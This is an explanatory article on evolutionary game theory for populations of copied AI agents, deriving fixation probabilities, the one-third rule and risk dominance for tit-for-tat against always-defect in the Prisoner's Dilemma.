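# Do weak-selection results for the Prisoner's Dilemma predict which conditionally cooperative AI agents persist?

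## What does it mean for an agent type to persist when agents are copied?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games with one another and leave copies at rates that depend on their payoffs. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) traces it to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. The paper interprets the same equations either genetically, where successful types have more offspring, or culturally, where individuals imitate others who do better. Neither interpretation requires the players to be rational or to be animals.

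Suppose a firm runs twenty AI agents that deal with one another in pairs, trading data or lending computing time, and records what each one earns. Every week it replaces one agent with a copy of a high earner and retrains the copy a little on recent work. Some agents keep their side of a bargain whatever happens, some never do, and some keep it only with partners that kept theirs. Which of these types will the firm be running a year later?

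In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes whole companies that would work roughly like this, whose owners copy, distil, merge and evolve their AI workers. He put the odds on that picture at 25%. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a small version in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, with twenty agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. The agents answered arithmetic questions for pay over 25 rounds without knowing the payment rule. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged for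 every token (word fragment) of output, because prompts that suppressed written working were cheaper to run.

These agents never interacted, so what each one earned did not depend on which others were present. Game theory applies to the firm's agents because they do interact, and what each one earns depends on the others.

### Taking over, holding out, holding the largest share

Here, an agent type is a rule of behaviour that an agent can pass on to its copies, whether a strategy, a prompt or a trained disposition. A lineage is the chain of copies that runs back to one founder. One can persist without the other. In eight of the ten runs of the token-charging market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, yet a model had rewritten the prompt each time an agent was copied. The wording changed, but the disposition to answer without working spread. Whether a type persisted there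 depends on how narrowly we define types, and for questions about cooperation it makes sense to define them by the rule for treating partners.

A type can persist by taking over, so that the descendants of one newcomer fill all twenty places. It can also persist by resisting replacement, so that newcomers of other types rarely displace it once it fills the population. Or it can hold the largest share over a long period in which new types keep appearing and no takeover is permanent.

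A type that persists by one measure may not persist by another. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) computed takeover chances for every pair among 164 strategies. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise total payoff. The best at resisting invasion used a handshake, an opening pattern of moves by which a strategy recognises its own kind. In some populations, no type takes over. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who choose and prompt AI assistants by imitating successful users, with a small chance of a random switch. Over 2,000 generations, the population never settled on one type and kept fluctuating around a typical mix. In such a population, a type's average share is the only useful measure of its persistence.

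### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5 and the cooperator earns S = 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Wakeley and Nowak (2019) call this a paradox because players who all follow this reasoning earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

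Agents in the same firm meet repeatedly, so they can react to what their partners did before. The three strategies that matter most here are AllD, which always defects; AllC, which always cooperates; and TFT (tit-for-tat), which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. TFT is the simplest conditional cooperator, meaning a type that cooperates with some partners and not with others. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) recounts that TFT won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments but has known weaknesses. A single mistake can lock two TFT players into alternating defections. AllC players can also accumulate in a TFT population, because the two types behave identically when everyone cooperates.

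Now let TFT be type A and AllD type B, and let them play n rounds. Two TFT players cooperate throughout, so each earns a = Rn. A TFT player who meets AllD loses the first round and defects from then on, for a total of b = S + P(n−1). Its AllD partner takes the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff thereafter, so c = T + P(n−1). Two AllD players earn d = Pn each. If the length of the game varies, n can stand for the average number of rounds. With ten rounds, and AllC added for comparison, the totals are:

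| Total earned over ten rounds | against TFT | against AllC | against AllD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| AllC | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| AllD | 14 | 50 | 10 |

AllC has no defense against AllD, but TFT loses little to it. Against AllD, TFT earns one point less than AllD would, while against TFT it earns 16 points more than AllD would. If these are the only two strategies, each is therefore the best reply to itself. This holds whenever the number of rounds, n, is above (T−P)/(R−P), which is 2 for these payoffs. In shorter games, repetition doesn't help TFT, and AllD does at least as well as TFT against every opponent.

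### The invasion barrier in an infinite population

The older theory treats the population as infinitely large, so that luck averages out. Let x be the share of TFT, and let everyone meet everyone else at random. TFT then earns ax + b(1−x) on average and AllD earns cx + d(1−x). Replicator dynamics is the rule that a type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average payoff. For two types it becomes

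dx/dt = x(1−x)[(a−b−c+d)x − (d−b)].

The square bracket is simply TFT's payoff minus AllD's. It equals zero at

x* = (d−b)/(a−b−c+d),

the invasion barrier. Above x* the share of TFT grows until TFT is all there is, and below x* it shrinks to nothing. With the payoffs used here, d−b is always 1 and a−c is 2n−4, so the barrier is 1/(2n−3). That is one third for three rounds, one fifth for four, and one seventeenth (about 6%) for ten.

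A lone TFT player in an infinite population has a share of practically zero, which is below any barrier. It meets only defectors and earns 9 where they earn 10, so its type is certain to disappear. Longer games lower the barrier but never remove it, because TFT still loses a point in the first round. TFT can therefore persist once it is established, but on this theory it can't enter a population unless many TFT players arrive together or in a cluster. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) drops the assumption of an infinite population and reaches a different result.

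### Copying with luck: the Moran process

Twenty agents are few enough for luck to matter. The Moran process, which Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, adapted to games, repeats four steps:

1. Every agent plays every other agent, and its average payoff is π.
2. Its fitness is 1 − w + wπ.
3. The process picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness.
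4. The copy replaces an agent picked uniformly at random.

The number w is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 payoffs have no effect on which agents are copied, and at w = 1 fitness depends only on payoffs. In the ten-round game, one TFT agent among nineteen AllD agents averages 9, while the AllD agents average about 10.2. This gives the defectors a 13% fitness advantage at w = 1 but only about 1% at w = 0.01. Weak selection is the limit in which w is so small that copying is mostly chance and payoffs only slightly change the odds. In replicator dynamics w affects the speed of change but not its direction, so theorists working with infinite populations could ignore it.

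Sooner or later one type fills all N places. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that the descendants of a single newcomer do so, and for the Moran process it has an exact formula. Suppose i agents are of type A, with fitness fᵢ, and the rest are of type B, with fitness gᵢ. The count of A rises by one when an A leaves a copy and a B goes, and falls by one in the opposite case. Divide the chance of a fall by the chance of a rise and everything cancels except the ratio rᵢ = gᵢ/fᵢ. Write φᵢ for the chance that A wins from a count of i. Since φᵢ must equal its own expected value one step later,

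φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = rᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Each increment is thus the previous one multiplied by a ratio. The increments have to add up to 1, because A's chance is 0 with no A agents and 1 with nothing else. Solving for the chance from a count of one gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …),

where the last term multiplies all N−1 ratios.

If the types are equally fit, every ratio is 1, the denominator is N, and ρ = 1/N. This is also because, without selection, one founder's descendants eventually make up the whole population, and each of the N founders is equally likely to be that founder. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover only if ρ exceeds this neutral benchmark of 1/N, which is 5% in the firm.

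A takeover alone therefore doesn't show that the winning line had an advantage. The evidence for an advantage is how often and how fast takeovers happen. In a neutral Moran population of twenty, one founder's line needs about 380 replacements on average to take over. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition in which they replaced two random agents per round, for fifty replacements in all, and no line took over in any of the ten runs. In the token-charging market, which had almost the same turnover, one line took over in eight of ten runs, far too quickly to be explained by chance.

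By the formula, a lone TFT agent in the firm has a fixation probability of about 12% at w = 1, more than double the neutral 5%, even though it starts as the worst earner of the twenty. TFT agents earn less than AllD agents while there are only one or two of them, but more once there are three. A lone AllD agent takes over a firm full of TFT agents only about once in 15,000 attempts. Taylor and colleagues distinguish invading, where a single newcomer has higher fitness than the residents, from replacing, where its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Nowak and colleagues count a type as evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both invasion and replacement by the other type. In this example TFT meets both conditions, while AllD meets only the first, because selection opposes invasion by TFT but favors TFT replacing AllD.

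The result depends on N, n and w, and other values can reverse it. Under weak selection in a large population, the condition simplifies to the one-third rule, which requires the barrier to be below one third. In the same limit, the risk-dominant type, which earns more against an even mix of both types, has the larger share over time.

### Whole generations at once: the Wright–Fisher process

A firm may also retire its whole fleet at once when a new model comes out. The Wright–Fisher process describes that case. All N agents play and receive fitness as before, and then N draws fill the next generation, each picking a parent with probability proportional to fitness. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that programmers know this procedure as roulette-wheel selection.

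Here the number of copies can change by more than one at a time. A lone neutral agent among twenty has a 36% chance of leaving no copy in the next generation, and a lone TFT agent at w = 1 has a 40% chance. The neutral benchmark is still 1/N, because the argument that every founder is equally likely to take over doesn't depend on how many agents reproduce at a time. But the derivation above fails with these larger jumps, and Traulsen and Hauert note that fixation probabilities cannot be calculated exactly. Under weak selection, the two processes behave very similarly.

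*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that an idealised learner retrained on samples of its parent's output also follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly, while real networks add a measurable bias of their own. The individuals in this process are training samples, not agents, so the result describes how faithfully a copy inherits from its parent but doesn't predict which agents persist.

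### What the results assume

An operator can copy an agent by duplicating its weights (the numbers a model learned in training), reusing its prompt, or distilling it, which means training a student model on its output. Biological terms apply only loosely to these methods. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts fine-tuning as reproduction and a change in the data mix or in training on human feedback as mutation, so one retraining run can be both. The formulas are stricter and rest on six assumptions.

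1. Payoffs are constant. Duplicating weights or a prompt leaves a, b, c and d alone, but a retrained or distilled copy may earn a different amount from the same bargain.

2. Each copy has one parent and matches it exactly. Untouched weights and verbatim prompts meet this condition, whereas a distilled student picks up its teacher's dispositions when the two share base parameters, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no such hidden transfer between different base models.

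3. The set of strategies is fixed. Exact copying of weights or prompts can't add a strategy, but rewriting and retraining can, and do so on purpose: a statement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, warns that evolving AI could improve by design without waiting for useful random mutations.

4. Encounters are random. No method of copying guarantees this, since an operator may put copies of one parent to work together, and Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, review how such structure affects the outcome.

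5. The population size is constant. A firm with a fixed budget comes close, but duplicating weights or a prompt is so cheap that a successful type could multiply without displacing anyone.

6. Mutation is rare, so that one newcomer's fate is settled before the next newcomer appears. Verbatim copies of weights or prompts don't mutate at all, while a firm that retrains or distils every copy risks a change of type at every replacement.

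The second and sixth assumptions are the most visibly doubtful in practice. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, which hosted 1.86 million of them, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. If the changes were random copying errors, the two would resemble the parent more than they resemble each other. The study measured resemblance from published metadata, such as licence, language and task, so the finding is indirect evidence about behaviour, but it suggests that changes are frequent and tend in the same direction.

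The experiments also differ widely in how they handle mutation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* gave each heritable trait a 0.25% chance of random replacement, while Pilgrim and colleagues had a model rewrite every prompt it copied. The rewriting may itself have been biased toward accuracy, which rose from 38% to 67% in their neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. With ten runs, though, that rise was not statistically significant.

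## When does weak selection favour a conditional cooperator over a defector?

In the firm of twenty, a lone TFT agent has a 12% chance of taking over when w = 1. Calculating that chance requires summing nineteen products of fitness ratios, and the sum must be recalculated for each new game length, fleet size or w. This is easy by computer, and *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares several methods and supplies code. But a list of computed probabilities doesn't show which features of a game favour a cooperator. Weak selection is useful because, for small w, the sum reduces to one inequality in a, b, c, d and N.

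### From the exact formula to an inequality

With i agents of type A in the population, the average payoffs are

π_A(i) = [a(i−1) + b(N−i)] / (N−1)

π_B(i) = [ci + d(N−i−1)] / (N−1).

The terms i−1 and N−i−1 appear because no agent plays itself. Write hᵢ for the gap π_A(i) − π_B(i), which is negative while A earns less than B. The ratios in the exact Moran formula, ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + …), are then

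rᵢ = (1 − w + wπ_B(i)) / (1 − w + wπ_A(i)).

When w is small, every ratio is close to 1, and rᵢ ≈ 1 − whᵢ. Multiplying numbers this close to 1 just adds up their small parts, so the product of the first k ratios is about 1 − w(h₁ + … + h_k). The denominator contains N−1 such products. The gap h₁ turns up in all of them, h₂ in all but one, and the final gap only in the last. Therefore

ρ ≈ 1 / (N − w[(N−1)h₁ + (N−2)h₂ + … + h_(N−1)]).

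This probability exceeds 1/N exactly when the square bracket is positive. Early losses count far more than late gains. In the firm, a one-point disadvantage for a lone newcomer counts nineteen times as much as a one-point advantage for the newcomers when only one resident is left.

Putting in the payoffs and summing turns the bracket into N/6 times the difference between the two sides of the following inequality, which Nowak and colleagues derived as the condition for weak selection to favour A replacing B:

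a(N−2) + b(2N−1) > c(N+1) + d(2N−4).

With two agents it reduces to b > c, since all that matters then is which of them earns more from the other. In a large population the constants stop mattering, and dividing by N leaves

a + 2b > c + 2d.

This condition is equivalent to a − c > 2(d − b), so what A gains over B against an A partner must be more than twice what A loses against a B partner. If each type is the best reply to itself, the invasion barrier is x* = (d − b)/[(d − b) + (a − c)]. The condition then holds exactly when x* is below one third, which is known as the one-third rule.

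The inequality also gives a minimum population size. Let α = a+2b−c−2d and β = 2a+b+c−4d. Then

Nρ ≈ 1 / [1 − (w/6)(αN − β)],

so if α is positive, weak selection favours A in every population larger than β/α.

### Tit-for-tat against AllD

For the ten-round game, a = 30, b = 9, c = 14 and d = 10, so α = 14 and β = 43. The population must therefore be larger than 43/14, or about 3.1. Three agents are just too few, because the left side of the inequality is 75 and the right side is 76. Four agents are enough, because the left side is 123 and the right side is 110.

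The exact formula leads to the same conclusion even at w = 1, where the approximation is not guaranteed to hold. In a population of four, the fitness ratios are 34/27, 38/48 and 42/69. Their successive products are 1.259, 0.997 and 0.607, so ρ = 1/3.863, or about 0.259, which is above the neutral value of 0.25. In a population of three, ρ is 0.304, which is below the neutral value of 0.333.

Why should a very small population be bad for TFT? A TFT agent hands each AllD partner five points in the first round, and in a population of three that partner is half the competition. More rounds can make up for it. With the standard payoffs, the inequality becomes n > (6N+3)/(2N−4), which gives these minimum lengths:

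| Population size N | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 20 | 3.42 |
| very large | 3 |

The last row also follows from the barrier, which is 1/(2n−3) for these payoffs and falls below one third when n is above 3. So the firm's agents need to meet for only about three and a half rounds on average.

Weak selection does not favour unconditional cooperation (AllC) over AllD. With AllC as type A, the ten-round payoffs are a = 30, b = 0, c = 50 and d = 10, so a+2b (30) is less than c+2d (70). Longer games don't help, because they multiply both sides by the same factor, and neither do smaller populations. TFT passes the test because it earns more than AllC does against AllD (9 instead of 0) and because AllD earns less against it than against AllC (14 instead of 50). Neither difference would be enough alone. AllC is also far easier to displace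 than TFT. At w = 1, a lone AllD agent takes over a firm full of AllC agents 44% of the time.

The inequality gives only the direction of selection. For the firm, Nρ ≈ 1/(1 − 39.5w), so w = 0.001 raises a lone TFT agent's chance of taking over from 5% to about 5.2%. At w = 0.01 the approximation gives 8.3%, but the exact formula gives 6.6%. In a game with payoffs as high as 30, w = 0.01 is already too strong for the approximation to be accurate, though the inequality still gives the right direction at w = 1 in this example.

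### Why the threshold is a third

The algebra gives the fraction but doesn't really show why it takes that value. *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) offers an explanation based on whom the agents meet before the newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over.

Start with a single neutral newcomer in a Moran process and follow it until its type has either died out or taken over. On average, the process spends N/j steps with exactly j newcomers in the population. Many of those steps change nothing, because an agent replaces another of its own type. The chance that a step does change the count is 2j(N−j)/N². Multiplying the two gives the average number of changes that start from a count of j:

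2(N−j)/N.

In the firm this is 1.9 at a count of one, 1 at a count of ten and 0.1 at a count of nineteen. These values are proportional to N−j, the weights in the expansion of ρ. Only steps that change the count can affect the outcome, and they happen mostly while newcomers are scarce. On average over these steps in a large population, one third of an agent's partners are newcomers and two thirds are residents, whichever type the agent is. A's average payoff is therefore (a+2b)/3 and B's is (c+2d)/3, so the condition a+2b > c+2d means that A's average payoff is higher. Weak selection barely changes how long the process spends at each count, so the neutral weights still apply.

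The average covers every invasion attempt, and most attempts fail early. Among the attempts that succeed, the newcomers' share averages one half over the same kind of step. The failures belong in the average because payoffs affect whether an attempt fails.

The payoff gap changes linearly with the count, so the weighted sum is positive exactly when the gap is positive at a count of (N+1)/3. In a firm of twenty, that count is seven. Seven TFT agents among thirteen AllD agents average 15.6 points each and the AllD agents average 11.5, so weak selection favours TFT. A developer could test whether weak selection would favour a new agent type by running one large mixed population, with a third of the new type, and comparing the two types' average earnings. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that this is much easier than measuring a fixation probability, which would take a number of repeated experiments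 on the order of the population size.

A firm might also introduce several agents of the new type at once. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, show that the rule holds for any fixed number of newcomers in a large population. If the newcomers instead start as a substantial share y of the population, the paper's formula implies that selection helps them only if the barrier is below (1+y)/3. A starting share of 10%, for instance, raises the threshold from about 0.33 to 0.37.

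### Stability in a finite population

In the ten-round game, AllD is a strict Nash equilibrium: when everyone else defects, anyone who switches to TFT earns strictly less. Classical evolutionary game theory treats that as sufficient for stability, and calls such a type an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Yet a lone TFT agent takes over a population of twenty defectors more often than a neutral newcomer would. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a different standard for a population of N, written ESS_N. A resident type B meets it against A if both of these hold:

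- b(N−1) < c + d(N−2), which means that a lone A earns less than the residents do;
- a(N−2) + b(2N−1) < c(N+1) + d(2N−4), which means that under weak selection a lone A takes over less often than a neutral newcomer.

AllD passes the earnings test against TFT at every population size but fails the takeover test in populations of four or more. TFT passes both tests against AllD in populations of three or more. So only AllD is stable in a population of two, both are stable in a population of three, and only TFT is stable in larger populations. The classical definition counts both as stable at every population size.

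A strict Nash equilibrium can offer little protection because it only concerns what happens to the first few deviators. Nowak and colleagues show how little by making a, the payoff of two newcomers who meet, enormous and setting c to zero. At w = 1 in a large population, the chance that a lone newcomer's count rises to two before it falls to zero is then b/(b+d), and after that the newcomer almost always takes over. With b = 9 and d = 10, a newcomer that earns less than every resident on arrival takes over more than 47% of the time.

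The order of limits matters because, if the payoffs and w stay fixed while N grows, ρ shrinks to zero and the classical theory is right. Traulsen and colleagues show that the two notions of stability are opposite extremes of a single quantity, N times w, so which one applies to AI agents depends on how strong selection on them is. But Ohtsuki and colleagues note that, as long as w is small, a type with a barrier above one third has no advantage at any value of Nw. As Nw rises, a type needs an even lower barrier to gain an advantage.

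Small populations can also mislead because no agent meets itself, so an A agent has one fewer generous A partner than a B agent does. Taylor and colleagues give the example a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3, d = 1, in which A earns more than B against either type of partner. A would always win in an infinite population, but selection favours B in populations of up to 21. With five agents of each type, the A agents average 1.94 and the B agents 2.11. A firm that tests a cooperative agent in a team of ten could reject it for this reason alone, even though selection would favour it in a team of two hundred.

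Even in a large population, resistance to invasion does not guarantee resistance to takeover (fixation). Molina and Earn (2021) find that, for any population size, they can construct well-behaved payoffs and a selection process under which selection opposes the invasion of newcomers very similar to the residents but does not oppose their fixation. Slightly retrained copies of resident AI agents are newcomers of this kind.

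### When the whole generation changes at once

The Wright–Fisher process has no exact formula for ρ to expand. As Ohtsuki and colleagues report, Imhof and Nowak nevertheless proved the one-third rule for this process under weak selection in large populations. Because either type can play the newcomer, and B's barrier is 1−x*, the rule divides games into three cases:

- If x* is below one third, selection favours A replacing B and opposes B replacing A.
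- If x* is between one third and two thirds, selection opposes both replacements.
- If x* is above two thirds, selection favours B replacing A and opposes A replacing B.

For TFT against AllD with the standard payoffs, the barrier reaches two thirds at 2.25 rounds and one third at 3. Games shorter than 2.25 rounds favour AllD, games longer than 3 favour TFT, and in between each type resists the other. (Barriers between a third and a half matter again once new types keep arising.)

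Ohtsuki and colleagues extend their explanation to this process. Agents again meet residents twice as often as newcomers, but the number of changes at each count doubles, so the same small w has about twice the effect. At w = 0.001, a lone TFT agent in the firm has about a 5.4% chance of taking over, compared with 5.2% in the Moran process.

In small populations, the direction of weak selection can differ between the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes. In the Moran process, it depends on the sign of the payoff gap when (N+1)/3 agents play A. In the Wright–Fisher process, that number is N²/(3N−2), which is slightly lower. With twenty agents, the numbers are 7 and 6.9, and the difference hardly ever matters. In the game a = 22, b = 2, c = 1, d = 12, whose barrier is 10/31 (about 0.32), the Moran condition for weak selection to favour A simplifies to N + 1 > 0, which holds at every population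 size. The Wright–Fisher condition simplifies to N² − 10N + 20 > 0, which fails for every N from 3 to 7.

When N = 3, a lone A earns 4.5 points less than the residents, and two A agents earn 11 points more than the one remaining B. The Moran process weights these gaps 2 to 1, giving −9 + 11 = 2. The Wright–Fisher process weights them 5 to 2, giving −22.5 + 22 = −0.5. The totals differ partly because Wright–Fisher redraws the whole generation at once, so the number of newcomers can go from one to three and skip two, where A's advantage is large. The ten-round game is far from such borderline cases, and weak selection favours TFT from four agents upward under either process.

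If a type earns more than its rival against both kinds of partner, as AllD does against AllC, selection favours it at any w. In *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2017) prove, without assuming weak selection, that a single newcomer of such a type keeps a positive chance of taking over a Wright–Fisher population, however large the population grows. TFT has no such guarantee against AllD, because it starts at a disadvantage.

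### How general is the rule?

No firm is likely to follow either process exactly. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, credit Lessard and Ladret with the broadest result, a proof that the one-third rule holds for every process in the domain of Kingman's coalescent. This coalescent is a standard model of ancestry in which lines of descent, traced back in time, merge two at a time, with every pair equally likely to merge next. Roughly, its domain includes any process in which no individual leaves a very large share of the next generation.

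Ancestry gives a second explanation of the fraction. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, re-derive the rule by following lines of descent backwards. Roughly, selection can change something only when an A agent and a B agent compete for a place, and their payoffs depend on the type of a third agent, the partner. If all the A agents descend from one founder, the partner is an A only if its line of descent merges with the A agent's before either merges with the B agent's. Three lines form three pairs, and if each pair is equally likely to merge first, the partner is an A one time in three.

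AI agents could easily violate the condition behind this argument, since an operator can load one agent's weights into any number of places at once. Suppose that each round of copying picks one parent in proportion to fitness and gives its type to a random share q of a large fleet. All three lines may then merge at the same moment, and the threshold falls from one third to

(1−q)/(3−2q).

If copies of one agent fill half the fleet each time, the barrier must be below one quarter. In a four-round game, TFT has a barrier of one fifth and loses its advantage once the share filled, q, exceeds two thirds. In a ten-round game, it keeps the advantage until q reaches 14/15, or about 93%. If the copies fill the entire fleet, the barrier would have to be below zero, which is impossible however many rounds are played. In the firm at w = 1, a lone TFT agent would then have a 9 in 203 chance of becoming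 the parent, or 4.4%, which is below the neutral 5%. Its chance is lower because TFT's advantage comes from meeting other TFT agents, and this agent has to win before there are any.

*On selection in finite populations* (Molina and Earn, 2017) discusses generalised Wright–Fisher models, which match the original model in the mean and variance of each generation's change but can differ greatly from it in how long a type takes to take over the population or disappear.

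### When copying responds to payoffs in an unusual way

The formulas so far assume that fitness rises linearly with payoff. Wu and colleagues relax that assumption for two families of process. In one, agents reproduce according to some increasing function of payoff. In the other, two agents compare payoffs, and one adopts the other's type with a probability that depends on the gap. In both families, the one-third rule holds even if the response to payoffs is nonlinear, as long as its slope at zero is positive. A steeper slope has the same effect as a larger w.

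The one-third threshold can fail if the probability of copying is flat where payoffs are equal. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that copies another with probability 1/(1+exp(−Δ³)), where Δ is the other's payoff advantage multiplied by a small selection intensity. This agent nearly ignores small differences and reacts sharply to large ones. The weighted sum then contains the cubes of the payoff gaps, and in a large population the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.38, which makes invasion somewhat easier.

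The other example sets fitness to 1 plus the cube of the scaled payoff. The barrier alone then doesn't determine whether weak selection favours the conditional cooperator, because the absolute level of the payoffs also matters. A three-round game between TFT and AllD has a barrier of exactly one third, so under the ordinary rule TFT is on the borderline of being favoured in a large population. Cubic fitness favours TFT in that game because two TFT agents earn 9 points each, the highest payoff available, and cubing magnifies high payoffs most. An operator who copies agents mainly for outstanding results could therefore help conditional cooperators, at least while selection remains weak.

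A stricter copying policy could prevent TFT agents from spreading. Wu and colleagues exclude processes in which the worse performer can copy the better one but never the reverse, because these have no meaningful weak-selection limit. Chance affects how long such a process takes but not its outcome, so every fixation probability is 0 or 1. The firm of twenty copies a high earner every week. If the lowest earner is therefore never copied, a lone TFT agent among defectors never will be, since it averages 9 points and they average about 10.2. With noisy earnings, a TFT agent could sometimes be copied because it came out ahead by luck. Even so, weak-selection theory may well not cover the most obvious way to run such a firm.

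Payoffs may also depend on the make-up of the population in ways that four numbers can't capture. A shared record of who kept their bargains, for example, might be worth little until half the agents contribute to it. For such cases, Ohtsuki and colleagues replace the one-third rule with an integral over all possible shares x of type A:

∫₀¹ (1−x)[F_A(x) − F_B(x)] dx > 0,

where F_A and F_B are the two types' average payoffs at that share. The factor 1−x is the same early weighting as before. If the contributors earn one point less than the others until they make up half the population, they must earn more than three points extra from then on for weak selection to favour them.

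If a firm also decides which agents deal with each other, neither the inequality nor the integral applies directly. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* proves that a first-order expansion in w exists for any spatial structure and any starting arrangement of types. Its terms come from solving a system of linear equations, and for most models of interest the size of that system grows only polynomially with the population. An operator who knew which of the firm's agents deal with each other could compute the corresponding condition.

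## Which type prevails in the long run when new types keep arising?

A firm that keeps retraining its copies keeps producing newcomers, so no takeover is final. TFT may displace AllD one year and lose to it the next, so persistence depends on which of the two the firm runs for longer. The one-third rule doesn't determine that, because it compares a newcomer's chance of taking over with a neutral newcomer's. Selection can lower TFT's chance of taking over below the neutral chance and still leave the firm running TFT most of the time, as long as it lowers AllD's chance even more.

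### Risk dominance

If two types are each the best reply to themselves, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call the one that earns more against an even mix of both risk-dominant. Type A is risk-dominant if

a + b > c + d,

which is the same as an invasion barrier below one half. For TFT against AllD, with the payoffs used so far, this requires more than 2.5 rounds.

Two papers from 1993, one by the economists Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and one by Peyton Young, tied this criterion to long-run behaviour. In their models, agents normally switch to whatever does best against the current population, and occasionally switch by mistake. If agents play 2.75 rounds on average, TFT's barrier is 0.4. A population of 100 then needs about 40 mistakes at nearly the same time to leave AllD, and about 60 to leave TFT. If mistakes have a small probability ε, those events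 have probabilities of roughly ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰, so as ε shrinks, the population spends nearly all its time at TFT.

*Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) points out that in the Moran process a single newcomer's type can take over the population by chance, so a takeover doesn't require forty simultaneous mistakes. The risk-dominant type may still prevail, but for a different reason, and not always.

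### Jumping between uniform populations

The method for finding which type prevails rests on a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof. If mutations are so rare that each new type dies out or takes over before the next appears, the population almost always consists of a single type, and its history is a series of switches from one type to another.

Suppose each copy has the same small chance u of turning out to be the other type. A population of type B produces a lone A about once every 1/u replacements, and that A takes over with probability ρ_A. The population therefore stays at B for about 1/(uρ_A) replacements, and by the same argument it stays at A for about 1/(uρ_B). So the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is ρ_A/ρ_B. (If mutation in one direction is more common than in the other, the ratio of the two mutation rates multiplies this figure, as García and Traulsen (2012),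 in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, note.)

The ratio is easier to calculate than either probability. In the Moran derivation, each step in A's chance of winning was the previous one multiplied by rᵢ = gᵢ/fᵢ. The first step, from no A agents to one, is ρ_A. The last step, from N−1 to N, is the chance that A loses when only one B remains, which is ρ_B. So ρ_B = ρ_A × r₁r₂…r_(N−1), and

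ρ_A/ρ_B = (f₁/g₁)(f₂/g₂)…(f_(N−1)/g_(N−1)).

For the ten-round game in the firm of twenty, this product is about 1,850 at w = 1. With only TFT and AllD to choose from, the firm would run TFT 99.95% of the time.

When w is small, each factor is about 1 + whᵢ, where hᵢ is again the payoff gap between A and B at a count of i. The product is then 1 plus w times the sum of all the gaps, or

ρ_A/ρ_B ≈ 1 + w[(N/2)(a+b−c−d) − a + d].

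In a large population the first term in the bracket dominates, and its sign depends only on whether A is risk-dominant. The threshold is one half here and one third for takeovers because the gaps are weighted differently. The weights are proportional to N−i in a takeover by A and to i in a takeover by B. The time ratio combines both, and since N−i and i add up to N, every gap has equal weight. The average count is N/2, so the result depends on which type earns more when the population is evenly split.

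### When the two criteria disagree

The two criteria disagree when the barrier lies between one third and one half. At 2.75 rounds, the total payoffs are a = 8.25, b = 1.75, c = 6.75 and d = 2.75. TFT is risk-dominant because a+b is 10 and c+d is 9.5. But weak selection opposes TFT's takeover because a+2b is 11.75 and c+2d is 12.25.

In a fleet of 100 agents at w = 0.01, a lone TFT agent takes over a population of defectors in about 0.89% of attempts, and a lone AllD agent takes over a TFT population in about 0.75%. Both rates are below the neutral 1%, so the fleet switches type less often than it would by chance. Yet it is all TFT about 54% of the time. This advantage grows quickly with fleet size. With 1,000 agents and the same game and w, the fleet is all TFT about 90% of the time.

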